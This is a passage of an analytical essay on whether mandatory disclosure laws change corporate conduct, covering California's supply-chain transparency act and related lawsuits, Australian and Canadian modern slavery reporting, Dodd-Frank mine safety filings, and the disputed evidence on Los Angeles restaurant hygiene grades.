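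The effects were larger among firms that campaign groups monitored and firms with more socially minded institutional investors. They were also larger where suppliers operated in countries with a high risk of labour abuse, where customers cared more about the issue, and where the Act did most to make firms' information comparable.

This pattern is a good reason to think that the law caused at least some of the change. A campaign group that follows a company raises p in the cost condition, the chance that somebody notices abuse, and the Act gave such groups every firm's answers to the same five questions. KnowTheChain, which scores companies on how they deal with forced labour, gave the electronics manufacturer Amphenol 9 points out of 100 in 2018 and argued that the company complied with neither the Californian Act nor the British one. Amphenol's shareholders proposed more transparency about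 its supply chain, citing the risk to the company as well as to workers. But campaign groups tend to follow famous brands, which may have been improving their purchasing faster than other companies for reasons unrelated to the law.

### How far the result can be trusted

Ratings of "human-rights performance" usually draw in part on what companies publish about their own policies. A supplier that adopts a code of conduct because a Californian customer insisted on one could therefore raise its score without improving conditions in its factories.

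The decline in recorded labour-law violations is stronger evidence that suppliers' conduct changed. Suppliers do not normally announce their own violations, so a regulator, a court or a journalist has to find them. If the Act brought more scrutiny, recorded violations should have risen even if conduct stayed the same. However, the decline covers only suppliers whose violations somebody records, and these are unlikely to include a Thai fishing boat with a captive crew.

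A 15% improvement among covered firms' suppliers could greatly overstate the reduction in harm, because some of it may come from firms dropping their worst suppliers. If a retailer leaves a factory that confiscates passports and a less selective buyer takes its place, the retailer's supply chain is cleaner but the workers are no better off. The retailer has still changed its conduct, and its remaining suppliers now have a reason to treat workers better.

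The Act covers any large retailer with shops in California, but under the sorting rule, a national chain based in Ohio with 10% of its business in California would probably end up in the comparison group. Yu argues that such mistakes should make an effect harder to find, which is true as long as the misplaced firms responded in the same direction as the other covered firms.

The makeup of the covered group is more worrying. In Yu's version, at least, about 230 of the 282 covered firms had their headquarters in California. The comparison is then largely between California and everywhere else, and anything else that happened to Californian companies after 2010 could be mistaken for an effect of the Act. For instance, Congress ordered companies in 2010 to report on conflict minerals, which gave the state's many electronics firms a separate reason to investigate their suppliers.

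Yu's results offer some reassurance, because they show covered firms making an expensive change of another kind. The study followed 2,615 retailers and manufacturers from 2008 to 2014 and looked at whether they bought other companies in their supply chains. Yu reasoned that the Act made it riskier to depend on outside suppliers, so some firms would prefer to own them. The chance that a covered firm made such a purchase in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points relative to other firms, against a sample average of 3%. The increase came mainly from purchases of companies further up the supply chain. Covered firms also cut the number of suppliers they used. Their acquisitions of other kinds did not increase, which is evidence against a general rise in acquisitions by Californian companies.

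However, an extra 1.4 percentage points among 282 firms means only about four more firms a year making such a purchase. Owning a factory makes it easier to prevent abuse there, but ownership alone does not show that these firms tried to prevent it.

It is unclear how long the improvement lasted. *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a Boston College research brief that seems to describe Guoman She's study, mentions 1,500 firms and nearly 10,000 yearly observations from 2005 to 2016, which includes about six years after the Governor signed the Act. An average over those six years could reflect a steady improvement or a burst of activity around 2012 that later faded.

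### What retailers published

For *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey and colleagues searched the websites of 105 publicly traded retailers with stores in California, about half of them sellers of clothing and shoes. They searched during the first ten days of January 2012, just after the Act took effect, and found disclosures from 87 retailers (83%), more than they had expected. Of those 87, 43 lacked the required link on their homepage.

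The researchers then scored each statement on the five topics, giving zero points if the firm left a topic out, one for a general remark and two for more extensive information, for a maximum of ten. Of the 87 firms that disclosed anything, 78 mentioned all five topics, but 50 of them gave extensive information on none, and only four did so on every topic. The average score among disclosers was 5.67, slightly more than the five points a firm would get for a general remark on each topic. Firms gave the least detail on audits and staff training, with only eight providing extensive information on each.

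Even the better statements told readers little. On checking supply chains for risk, the clothing retailer Destination Maternity earned one point for saying that its staff or a third party periodically audited "selected vendors". The pharmacy chain CVS Caremark earned two, the maximum, for describing an ethics policy that followed international labour conventions and saying that outside auditors monitored compliance. Neither passage gives the number of audits or their findings, and most of the CVS passage could appear unchanged in another company's statement.

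The study's sample probably makes the law look more effective than it is, because big retailers are more exposed to public opinion than companies such as industrial valve makers. Clothing and footwear retailers, which have the most notorious supply chains, were more likely to disclose and wrote more when they did. KnowTheChain later spent two years examining a sample of 500 companies that it thought the Act covered. Sustainable Brands reports that KnowTheChain's first lesson for future laws was to improve transparency.

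Investors seem to have taken the Act more seriously than the companies did in their disclosures. Birkey and colleagues found that the 105 retailers' shares fell by a combined 2.29% relative to the market in the three-day periods around the state senate's vote and the Governor's signature. Among clothing and footwear retailers, the combined fall was 3.22%. The researchers suggest that investors feared public exposure, which might also explain why managers then wrote so little.

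That would be a large loss for a requirement to publish a web page, so investors may have expected firms to spend substantial amounts on their supply chains. But, as with the votes on the British Act, unrelated news in those few days could have moved every retailer's shares. Cousins and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in Britain, with no average reaction and better returns in high-risk industries. These results conflict, so share prices are weak evidence either way.

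### Can consumers tell the difference?

The legislature meant the disclosures for shoppers. Chilton and Sarfaty (2017), in *The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes*, used survey experiments to examine whether consumers can tell good disclosures from bad ones. Researchers in such experiments randomly assign people to read different texts, so a consistent difference in their answers must come from the texts. Chilton and Sarfaty argue that laws like California's are unlikely to produce the pressure on companies that governments hope for.

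The retailers' statements make that argument plausible. A shopper who compared the Destination Maternity and CVS passages might prefer the longer one, but even an expert could not tell from them which company's suppliers treated workers better, because the passages leave out the facts needed to judge. Surveys also ask people to read the statements, which is more attention than most statements will get from shoppers.

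Guoman She's findings could hold even if shoppers never read the statements. Shoppers may still react to a newspaper story or a low score from a campaign group, and a company can change its purchasing because it expects that reaction. The improvement was larger where campaigners and investors were paying attention, which fits this explanation. But if shoppers don't read the statements, the Act is probably least effective at its official purpose of informing consumers.

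### Cat food, chocolate and the safe harbor

Since the statements did not tell customers whether a product involved forced labour, some customers sued to make companies tell them. In 2015 buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued its maker, Nestlé. They alleged that some varieties contained seafood from Thai supply chains in which small fishing boats used forced labour, and that Nestlé should have disclosed at the point of sale that the product likely contained such seafood. They could not sue under the Transparency Act, so they relied on California's general laws against unfair competition and false advertising.

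Nestlé replied that the legislature had already decided what companies must say about forced labour and had asked only for a statement on a website. The judge agreed, as Midpage's *Barber v. Nestlé USA, Inc* (2015) explains. Under California's "safe harbor" doctrine, nobody can use a general consumer law to attack conduct that a more specific law permits. Because the legislature had considered the subject and chosen limited disclosures, Nestlé did not have to disclose anything more to its customers. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nestlé lawsuit re forced labour in Thai fishing industry*, a company must disclose its efforts to prevent forced labour but not the actual risk of it.

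The main question in the case was whether the disclosure the Act requires is also the most that companies can be made to disclose. The customers argued that nothing in the Act permits companies to stay silent at the point of sale. This was a fair point, particularly because the Act expressly preserves remedies under other laws. The judge's view that the Act does set a maximum also has support. A legislature that considered how much companies should disclose presumably also decided what to leave out, and it would be odd for courts to add a label to every tin. The law firm Mintz (2016) adds that tracing forced labour to a particular food product is virtually impossible in practice.

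The customers also claimed that Nestlé's supplier code and website implied that its supply chain was free from forced labour. The judge held that these statements were aspirational, partly because Nestlé acknowledged in them that suppliers might fall short, and dismissed the case without allowing the customers to try again.

Other suits followed the same pattern. One customer sued Costco over prawns from Thailand, and others sued chocolate companies over child and slave labour on the farms that grow their cocoa. Cal Corporate Law's *Court Applies Safe Harbor Doctrine To CA Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2016) accused plaintiffs' lawyers of trying to turn the Act into "a litigation goldmine", but the suits earned them very little.

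The leading decision on appeal is the Ninth Circuit's *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018), which concerned chocolate labels. The judges called the labour practices "reprehensible" but held that Mars had no duty to mention them on the packet, because it had not made a false claim and the way workers harvest cocoa is not a physical defect that affects the central function of chocolate. The court heard seven related appeals together, and reached the same result in *Dana v. Hershey* (2018) a month later.

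The appeal judges did not rule on the safe-harbor defence, as Faegre Drinker's *No Duty to Disclose Labor Issues on Product Labels* notes, so its standing is less secure than the Nestlé case alone would suggest. But the Transparency Act helped Mars in another way. One test of an unfair business practice is whether it causes substantial injury. The court thought that leaving slave and child labour off the label did not, because information about them was already available on Mars's website under the Act. This is ironic, as Faegre Drinker (2018) says, because a law intended to inform shoppers became a reason why a company did not have to inform them on the packet.

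A company that makes a definite claim is in a weaker position. In 2019 a customer named Renee Walker sued Nestlé over chocolate that it labelled "sustainably sourced", alleging that child slaves had harvested the cocoa. In March 2022 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Yu. Silence on a label and vague aspirations had both survived in court, which gives cautious lawyers one more reason to avoid precise statements. (California's AI law, SB 53, has its own rule against false statements.)

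The Act may now have a smaller effect than the two studies measured, because these rulings had left companies with much less reason to fear expensive lawsuits by 2018. Yu found that the extra purchases of suppliers were concentrated among firms with a higher risk of being sued. Yu's data end in 2014, before any court had rejected the customers' claims, and most of Guoman She's data also come from before the Nestlé ruling, when companies could still reasonably fear such lawsuits.

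### Weak documents and better conduct

The two main findings about the Act are compatible. Birkey and colleagues read what retailers had written by the second week of January 2012, while Guoman She followed a different, mostly Californian group of firms for several years afterwards. A company that had just begun to question its suppliers would have had little to report at the start.

A firm can also have good reasons not to report everything it does. Marilyn Croser, who directed the British campaign coalition CORE, expected companies reporting for the first time to be wary of releasing more information than others in their sector. Innovation Forum's *Are modern slavery statements lagging performance?*, a trade article that quotes Croser, says that early British statements did not clearly reflect the slow progress companies were making behind the scenes. It relies mostly on the impressions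 of people who work with large companies, so it shows only that the idea is plausible. Guoman She's results support the idea much more strongly.

At least some firms in California probably did change their conduct, so thin, similar statements like most of those in the British content studies don't show that companies did nothing. The firms that improved were disproportionately those that campaigners and investors were already watching, which suggests that the prospect of being questioned had more effect than anything in the statements. A manufacturer that no campaign group has heard of may well do as little as its thin statement suggests.

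## Australia and Canada: required content and fines for not reporting

Critics usually fault Britain's section 54 for having no compulsory content and no fine for failing to publish. Australia made some content compulsory in 2018, and Canada adopted both compulsory content and fines in a law that took effect in 2024. If the lack of these rules explains the poor British results, Australian and Canadian firms should have done better than British ones.

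### Australia's mandatory criteria

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 covers organisations with a yearly turnover of at least A$100 million, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. Under section 16, each statement must identify the organisation and describe its structure, operations and supply chains. It must describe the risks of modern slavery in those operations and supply chains, and what the organisation has done to assess and address those risks, including due diligence and any remediation (putting right the harm to workers). It must also explain how the organisation judges whether those actions work and how it consulted the companies it owns or controls, and include any other relevant information.

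An Australian firm that imports rubber gloves from Malaysia has to describe the risk of forced labour in Malaysian glove factories, even if it has done nothing about it, whereas a British firm can declare that it took no steps. But the Australian Act is still a disclosure-only law. Its criteria set the topics a statement must cover, but the firm decides what to say about each. One sentence about an annual policy review can count as an explanation of how the firm judges the effectiveness of its actions.

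The Australian government publishes the statements on a free online register, which makes them much easier to study than British ones because researchers can look up a company in one place and compare its statements from year to year. The Act sets no fine for firms that file nothing, though the government can name them publicly, according to an article on Mondaq. Because the register lists only firms that filed, the government must find the others before it can name them. The Attorney-General's Department began matching data to detect them in July 2025, more than six years after the Act passed, according to *Modern slavery compliance* by the compliance-software company ethiXbase360.

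### Two years of Australian statements

Like the British government, the Australian government had predicted a "race to the top". The Human Rights Law Centre, a campaigning legal charity, tested that prediction with academics and other rights groups. For *Paper Promises* (2022), they read the first statements of 102 companies that bought from four sectors with known problems: clothing from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit and vegetables from Australian farms.

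They assessed each statement in three steps. First, they checked whether it gave meaningful information on every mandatory criterion. Second, they compared the risks it described with public information about working conditions in the sector. A glove importer that wrote only about its warehouse staff in Sydney would fail this step. Third, they judged whether the company appeared to be taking effective action. The second step makes this a better test than most content studies because it checks the statement against information from outside the company.

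The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* (2022) found that 77% of these companies failed to meet the basic reporting requirements. Most also missed obvious risks.

The same coalition then read the second-year statements of 92 companies buying from the same four sectors for its report *Broken Promises*. The Human Rights Law Centre's *New report shows companies failing to act on modern slavery* (2022) gives the results. The share of companies failing to meet the basic requirements had fallen to 66%, including some that had filed nothing. Forty-three percent missed obvious risks. The number of companies taking some form of effective action had risen by 6%, but two in three still took none.

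Making the content compulsory did not get most of these companies to supply it. The 66% figure is not comparable with the estimate that 40% of British firms fail to comply, because an Australian statement could fail for leaving out one required criterion and British law does not require any particular content. The Australian researchers also chose sectors with notorious problems and wanted a tougher law, so their percentages probably do not describe all the companies that the Act covers.

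The second report also checked whether companies had kept the promises that many of them made in their first statements. The Human Rights Law Centre found that 56% of these commitments remained unfulfilled a year later. This method gets closer to measuring conduct than counting topics does, because a reader can check a specific promise, such as auditing ten factories by June. But the evidence still comes from the companies, so one that kept a promise and forgot to mention it would count as having broken it, and one that falsely reported success would count as having kept it. The kept promises also don't show what the law achieved, because some companies may have planned the work anyway.

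The improvement between the two years was modest, and without a comparison group the study could not show what caused it. The companies may have improved with practice, and they may also have taken more care after learning from the first report that someone was reading their statements. The scores for "effective action" should carry the least weight, because the researchers inferred action from the statements.

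### Canada's fine

Canada's Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour in Supply Chains Act covers much smaller companies. It applies to firms listed on a Canadian stock exchange, and to others with a business or assets in Canada that meet two of three tests: at least C$20 million in assets, at least C$40 million in revenue and at least 250 employees. Federal departments and state-owned companies must also report. A firm that fails to report commits an offence and risks a fine of up to C$250,000 (Public Safety Canada, *2024 Annual Report to Parliament*, 2024).

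Each report must cover seven topics: the firm's structure and supply chains, its policies and due diligence, its risks and how it manages them, remediation of any forced or child labour, remediation of income that families lose as a result, training, and how the firm assesses its own effectiveness. The lost-income topic is unusual. It is also sensible, because a buyer that drops a factory over forced or child labour can leave the workers poorer. In 2024, though, 91% of firms said it did not apply to them. Firms also complete an online questionnaire, and the government publishes their reports in a searchable catalogue.

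In Canada, 5,650 firms had filed by the first deadline of 31 May 2024. Of these, 4,853 said that no other country's supply-chain law applied to them. The Canadian law therefore produced several thousand documents that probably would not have existed without it, so it clearly succeeded in getting firms to publish.

The following year, 4,178 firms filed on time, 26% fewer, according to Ropes & Gray's *2025 Modern Slavery Reporting in Canada*. McCarthy Tétrault's *Modern Slavery Alert* (2025) attributes the fall mainly to new guidance under which firms that only sell or distribute goods need not report. Part of the fall was due to lateness, as filings in the two months after the deadline rose from 508 to 863. By the end of July the total, including government bodies, was 18% below the previous year's. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many firms should have filed.

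The government issued no orders and laid no charges in either year. Public Safety Canada, the department that ran the scheme, said it was focusing on making firms aware of the law, and it kept accepting late reports. Canada has therefore tested only the threat of a fine. Because the law introduced the fine together with the questionnaire, the catalogue and the required topics, we cannot tell from the filing figures how much the fine contributed. Enforcement could become stricter under a new ministry. On 9 July 2026 responsibility for the law passed to the Minister of Jobs and Families, a transfer intended to strengthen its implementation, according to the Canadian Jewellers Association's *Supply Chain Act's Bulletin Summer 2026* (2026).

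Even a fine that firms took seriously would mostly produce paperwork. Suppose a clothing importer sees a 10% chance of the full C$250,000 fine if it files nothing. Its expected loss is C$25,000, so it saves money by paying a consultant C$10,000 to write a report. Once it has filed a report on the seven topics, it no longer risks that fine, whatever the report says about its suppliers, so the fine gives it no reason to spend more on finding out who picked its cotton.

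### What Canadian firms said they did

The share of firms giving the desired answer rose on every main question in the questionnaire, and the law firm Blakes (2025) describes a "maturing compliance landscape". The number of firms giving those answers is less encouraging. In the table below, the 2024 counts are official, and the 2025 counts come from multiplying each percentage by the 4,178 firms that filed on time.

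| What firms reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and due diligence processes | 71.3% (4,031 firms) | 84.1% (about 3,514) |
| Training for employees | 44.4% (2,506) | 61.7% (about 2,578) |
| Ways of assessing their own effectiveness | 43.5% (2,455) | 51.2% (about 2,139) |
| Parts of the business or supply chain identified as risky | 38.2% (2,156) | 44.2% (about 1,847) |

About 500 fewer firms reported having policies in 2025 than in 2024, but the percentage rose because the number of firms without policies fell even faster. If the new guidance mainly freed small distributors that had never written a policy from having to report, the percentage would have risen without any company changing what it did. But slightly more firms reported training their staff in 2025, even though far fewer filed reports, so some companies probably did start training. The government also changed the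 questionnaire between the two years, which is another reason to be cautious about the trend.

Firms' answers about remediation are harder to believe. In 2025, 91% said it did not apply to them because they had identified no forced or child labour, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from Public Safety Canada's 2025 report to Parliament* (2025). Some of those firms surely have clean supply chains, but 56% of firms also said that year that they had not started to look for risks or had gaps in their assessments. A company can truthfully report that it has found no cases if it has not looked past its direct suppliers.

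The 2024 tables record that 42 firms, fewer than one in a hundred, had compensated victims or their families. This is the closest the official figures come to measuring harm. Some of the payments may have been large, but the figures do not link them to the reporting law.

### Which sentences could a reader check?

The Canadian department's 2024 report quotes passages from firms' reports without naming the firms. Five of these extracts show how much a reader can learn from required content. The table matches each one to the Canadian topic it covers and the Australian criterion it would meet.

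| What the firm wrote | Canadian topic | Australian criterion | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We select suppliers and service providers who are reputable" | Policies and due diligence | Actions taken | Nothing, since the firm names no supplier and no test of reputation |
| Buying electronics is thought to "likely have the highest risk" | Risks | Risks | Whether this fits public evidence about the firm's sectors |
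| The firm "does not engage any recruitment agencies for hiring temporary foreign workers" | Risks and their management | Actions taken | Whether any agency supplied workers |
| "We are working closely with the respective production partners to remediate the issues" | Remediation | Actions taken | Nothing, without the partners' names, the number of cases or a deadline |
| The firm "confirmed remedy to more than 1,400 workers in our supply chain" | Remediation | Actions taken | The number of workers and the payments, given access to records |

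All five extracts count towards the required content, so a scorer who checked only whether each topic appeared would rate the claim about reputable suppliers the same as the claim about recruitment agencies. But a document could disprove only the claim about agencies, and a single agency contract would be enough. The firm that avoids agencies also says it interviews temporary foreign workers privately a few months after hiring them, to confirm that they paid no fees for the job. A union or a journalist could check this by asking those workers.

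Only the last extract describes a measured event. The firm goes on to report over US$2.81 million in repaid recruitment fees, or about US$2,000 for each of the 1,400 workers if all of them received a repayment. A reporter could compare that amount with what recruiters usually charge, but to find the workers she would need the names of the factories, which the quoted passage does not give.

A company that filed all five extracts as its report would cover three of Canada's seven topics. It could cover the other four with sentences such as "We provide training to relevant employees", and a reader would learn almost nothing more. The department warns that its examples are not representative. It picked them to illustrate its own report, so the typical filing is probably vaguer.

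Required content helped make statements more informative. More firms had to write about the relevant subjects, and the Australian register let outsiders find missing risks and lapsed promises. But most of the Australian companies studied still left something out, and a firm can cover a required topic without saying anything specific enough to be proved false. There is little evidence on conduct in either country, because the Australian studies and Canadian figures do not track suppliers before and after the law, as Guoman She's study of California did.

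### From reporting to criminal liability

Professor John McMillan, who led Australia's official review of the Act, found no hard evidence that the Act had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery. This doesn't show that the Act failed, because the review covered only its first three years and harm is very hard to measure. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the review also concluded that the reporting-only approach had not always led to accountability.

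McMillan's report reached Parliament in May 2023 with 30 recommendations. The Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Modern Slavery Act Review* notes that these included penalties for breaking the reporting rules and a lower reporting threshold of A$50 million. McMillan also proposed a duty of due diligence and suggested that the government consider requiring firms to report the incidents and risks they had identified. A count of incidents would be fact disclosure, but it could mislead readers because the company that searches hardest will find the most cases and look the worst.

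The government took more than two years to begin detailed consultations, which ran from July 2025 to April 2026. Officials asked about civil penalties, new enforcement powers and revised criteria. They consulted a narrower group about compulsory due diligence and a power to declare certain matters high-risk, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Modern Slavery Act reform* (2025). In January 2026 the independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, Chris Evans, called for a risk-based due diligence duty in *Recommendations to strengthen Australia's modern slavery laws* (2026).

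On 16 July 2026 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, instead announced plans for a new crime of failing to prevent modern slavery, for companies with revenue above A$100 million. Companies that showed they took "reasonable steps" would have a defence. Rowland also promised civil penalties for breaking the existing reporting rules, so Australia would finally punish firms that file nothing. As in Britain, trade pressure seems to have hurried the decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the United States had threatened new tariffs of up to 12.5% less than two weeks earlier. The same American pressure led Canada to introduce a bill in June on imports made with forced labour, according to *Ottawa moves to tighten rules barring forced labour products from Canada* (Robertson, 2026).

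*"Red tape": Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Business Council of Australia, which represents large employers, objected that criminal penalties would lead companies to put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem. The objection has some force because of the reasonable-steps defence. Australia already has a similar crime of failing to prevent foreign bribery, with a maximum fine of at least A$36.4 million and a defence for companies with adequate procedures. Corrs Chambers Westgarth explains that official guidance on those procedures includes risk assessment, training and monitoring among its principles. A company can document all of these without achieving much. If courts accepted such documents as proof of reasonable steps, they would complete the process Edelman described, in which symbolic structures become the legal test of compliance.

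A prosecution would still differ from a reporting duty because it would begin with an actual case of forced labour, so the court could compare the company's file with what happened to particular workers. But somebody has to discover the case first, and a company that never looks at its cotton farms is unlikely to discover it.

Evans disagrees with the government on roughly this point. The Commissioner welcomed the criminal offence as "the right signal" but wanted reforms that would push businesses beyond "performative compliance" (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). In October Evans said the plans fell short and that large companies should have a legal duty to find and fix forced labour in their supply chains, according to EWTN News' *Australia's antislavery chief, who praised Catholics as 'national leader,' says reforms fall short* (2026). A regulator could enforce such a duty before anyone had found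 a victim.

The consultation on the new offence closed on 25 September 2026, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for 'failure to prevent' modern slavery* (2026). The government had not yet set the penalties when it announced the plan. The law firm Linklaters reports early indications that the government meant to pass the reforms by 2027, probably with a transition period. Until then, an Australian company that files no statement risks only having its name published.

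## Mine injuries, restaurant grades and conflict minerals: disclosing facts instead of policies

An Australian importer can meet every reporting criterion without publishing any figures recorded by outsiders. The disclosures required by some American rules consist almost entirely of such figures, and researchers have measured what happened after the rules took effect. The rules for mines and restaurants publicised what government inspectors had already found. A third rule required companies to investigate where their minerals came from, but most could not determine the source.

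### Mine safety records in financial reports

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which is mainly a reform of American banking, covers mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. They must list safety citations, deaths, penalties and pending safety cases in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which signifies a particularly serious breach, the company must announce it in a separate filing within four business days, as Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements* explains.

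Investors could already find this information, because mine operators had to report it to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, which put the records on its website. Section 1503 only required companies to copy existing records into documents that investors read, and it set no new safety standards. A study of its effects can therefore separate the value of publicizing the data from the value of collecting it.

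Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, they used the financial reports of 151 registered owners. At the registered owners' mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by 0.9%.

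Counting citations per inspection hour adjusts for how much time inspectors spend at the mines. If they issued 100 citations in 1,000 hours at one group of mines, the rate would be 0.10 an hour, and an 11% fall would bring it to 0.089. A simple count of citations would also fall if inspectors visited less often.

The three results support one another. Operators report their own injury figures, so a manager worried about investors might have left some injuries out. But inspectors write the citations, and those fell by nearly as much. The loss of productivity suggests that the improvement took extra work. A mine that had needed 1,000 hours of work to produce a given amount of coal would now need about 1,009, and a company that had changed only its paperwork would have no reason to need the extra nine.

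SEC registration is public, so researchers could also tell which companies were covered. Under California's supply-chain law, nobody outside the tax office could be sure of that. The study's comparison would still be misleading if some other pressure after 2010 had affected registered companies more than private ones.

Christensen and colleagues think investors reacted to information that was already on a government website because most of them either had not known about the inspectorate's data or had found it hard to use. They call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". A fund manager with shares in 200 companies will probably not search a mine inspectorate's records for each of them, but will see an SEC filing.

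Investors' behaviour fits this explanation. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* found that mutual funds' ownership of a company fell more than twice as much when the company announced an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investing reacted particularly strongly. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the company had announced it in a filing. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average share-price fall after a company disclosed a danger order at 0.39%, or $3.9 million for a company with a market value of $1 billion. The 1.4-point and 0.39% figures measure different things, and I would trust their direction more than their size.

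Hiding a citation was also risky. Crowell & Moring note that wilfully failing to disclose could bring penalties of up to $5 million for an individual and $25 million for a company, far more than the penalties for knowingly breaking the mine safety law itself. Mondaq (2012) explains that the data count as "filed" with the SEC, which exposes companies to liability under securities law. Because the inspectorate holds its own copy of every citation, anyone can prove an omission by comparing two public documents, whereas a company's statement that its suppliers are reputable can't be checked this way.

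Woody objects that the rule covers only SEC-registered companies, so it does nothing for miners who work for anyone else. The rule also came on top of safety standards, inspections and fines, so the 11% and 13% measure what publicity added to regulation and are weak evidence of what publicity could do alone.

Direct enforcement can have a larger effect. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined coal mines that inspectors had cited for a "flagrant" violation, which can cost the operator up to $220,000. After the citation, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Disclosure looks cheaper for each injury avoided, but the comparison is loose because these mines were selected for serious violations.

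### Grade cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. A restaurant starts an inspection with 100 points and loses five for food at the wrong temperature, three for evidence of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a lower score appears on the card as a number. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but the cards let customers see the results before sitting down.

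*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with tax records of restaurants' revenue. Where display was compulsory, grade cards raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.

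The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more in sales than a B. An owner who is two points short of an A and can make up the difference with a $1,000 refrigerator repair has good reason to do it. The cost condition works here as legislators hope, because customers can see the grade before they go in and can easily choose another restaurant nearby.

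Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. If that was right, disclosure had reduced harm as well as changing conduct, which very few studies of disclosure laws can show. The result became famous. Fung, Graham and Weil presented restaurant grading as a model for disclosure policy in *Full Disclosure*, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

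Inspectors could not influence hospital admissions, which also made them an important check on the inspection scores. Before the grade cards, scores formed a smooth curve, but afterwards an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest possible A. Jin and Leslie concluded that inspectors were probably overlooking occasional violations to spare restaurants a B, so higher scores might reflect more lenient inspections rather than cleaner kitchens.

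### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues discovered the problem while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grading around Seattle. They assumed the 20% effect was real and wanted to know how large a trial they would need to detect it. When they collected more years of Californian data, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before Los Angeles introduced its cards. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch.

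Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling as the outbreak ended. It also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants:

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

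Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which the outbreak had not reached. Their data began in 1995, too late to show the peak. Ho and colleagues ran the same model on the other Southern Californian counties, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, and found nearly the same "effect".

The model had a second flaw. Its design used two comparisons, one with other places and one with digestive illnesses that do not come from food. In full, the calculation is:

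Effect = (ΔF₁ − ΔF₂) − (ΔD₁ − ΔD₂)

F is hospital admissions for foodborne illness and D is admissions for other digestive illness, both on a logarithmic scale. Δ is the change after grading began, 1 is Los Angeles and 2 is the comparison area. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison area, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the comparison area. The effect is (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or approximately zero.

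In their version, Jin and Leslie assumed that foodborne and other illnesses followed a single trend in the comparison area. This replaces a 0.19 fall in foodborne illness and a 0.09 rise in other illnesses with a shared fall of 0.05, which matches neither. Los Angeles then seems to have done much better than its neighbours on foodborne illness and much worse on other illnesses, and the estimated effect becomes −0.28. That implies a fall of about a quarter, even though the data show no difference between the two places.

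Jin and Leslie defended the original conclusion in a reply published in 2019. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grade cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which could explain the second result.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this was implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the model showed an equally large effect across the region within the first quarter of 1998.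 They also quote Jin and Leslie accepting that results from the corrected model are "more trustworthy". The outbreak is a much better explanation, and the 20% finding should no longer count as evidence for disclosure.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Diners responded to the grades, and restaurants probably became somewhat cleaner because they now had a financial reason to. Without the illness result, though, it is harder to say how much of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors.

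Ho and colleagues did not rule out an effect of grading on health. Los Angeles County had only 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for the illnesses that Jin and Leslie counted, so one contaminated batch of eggs can hide any effect of cleaner kitchens. In an earlier summary of the work, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that sounder methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

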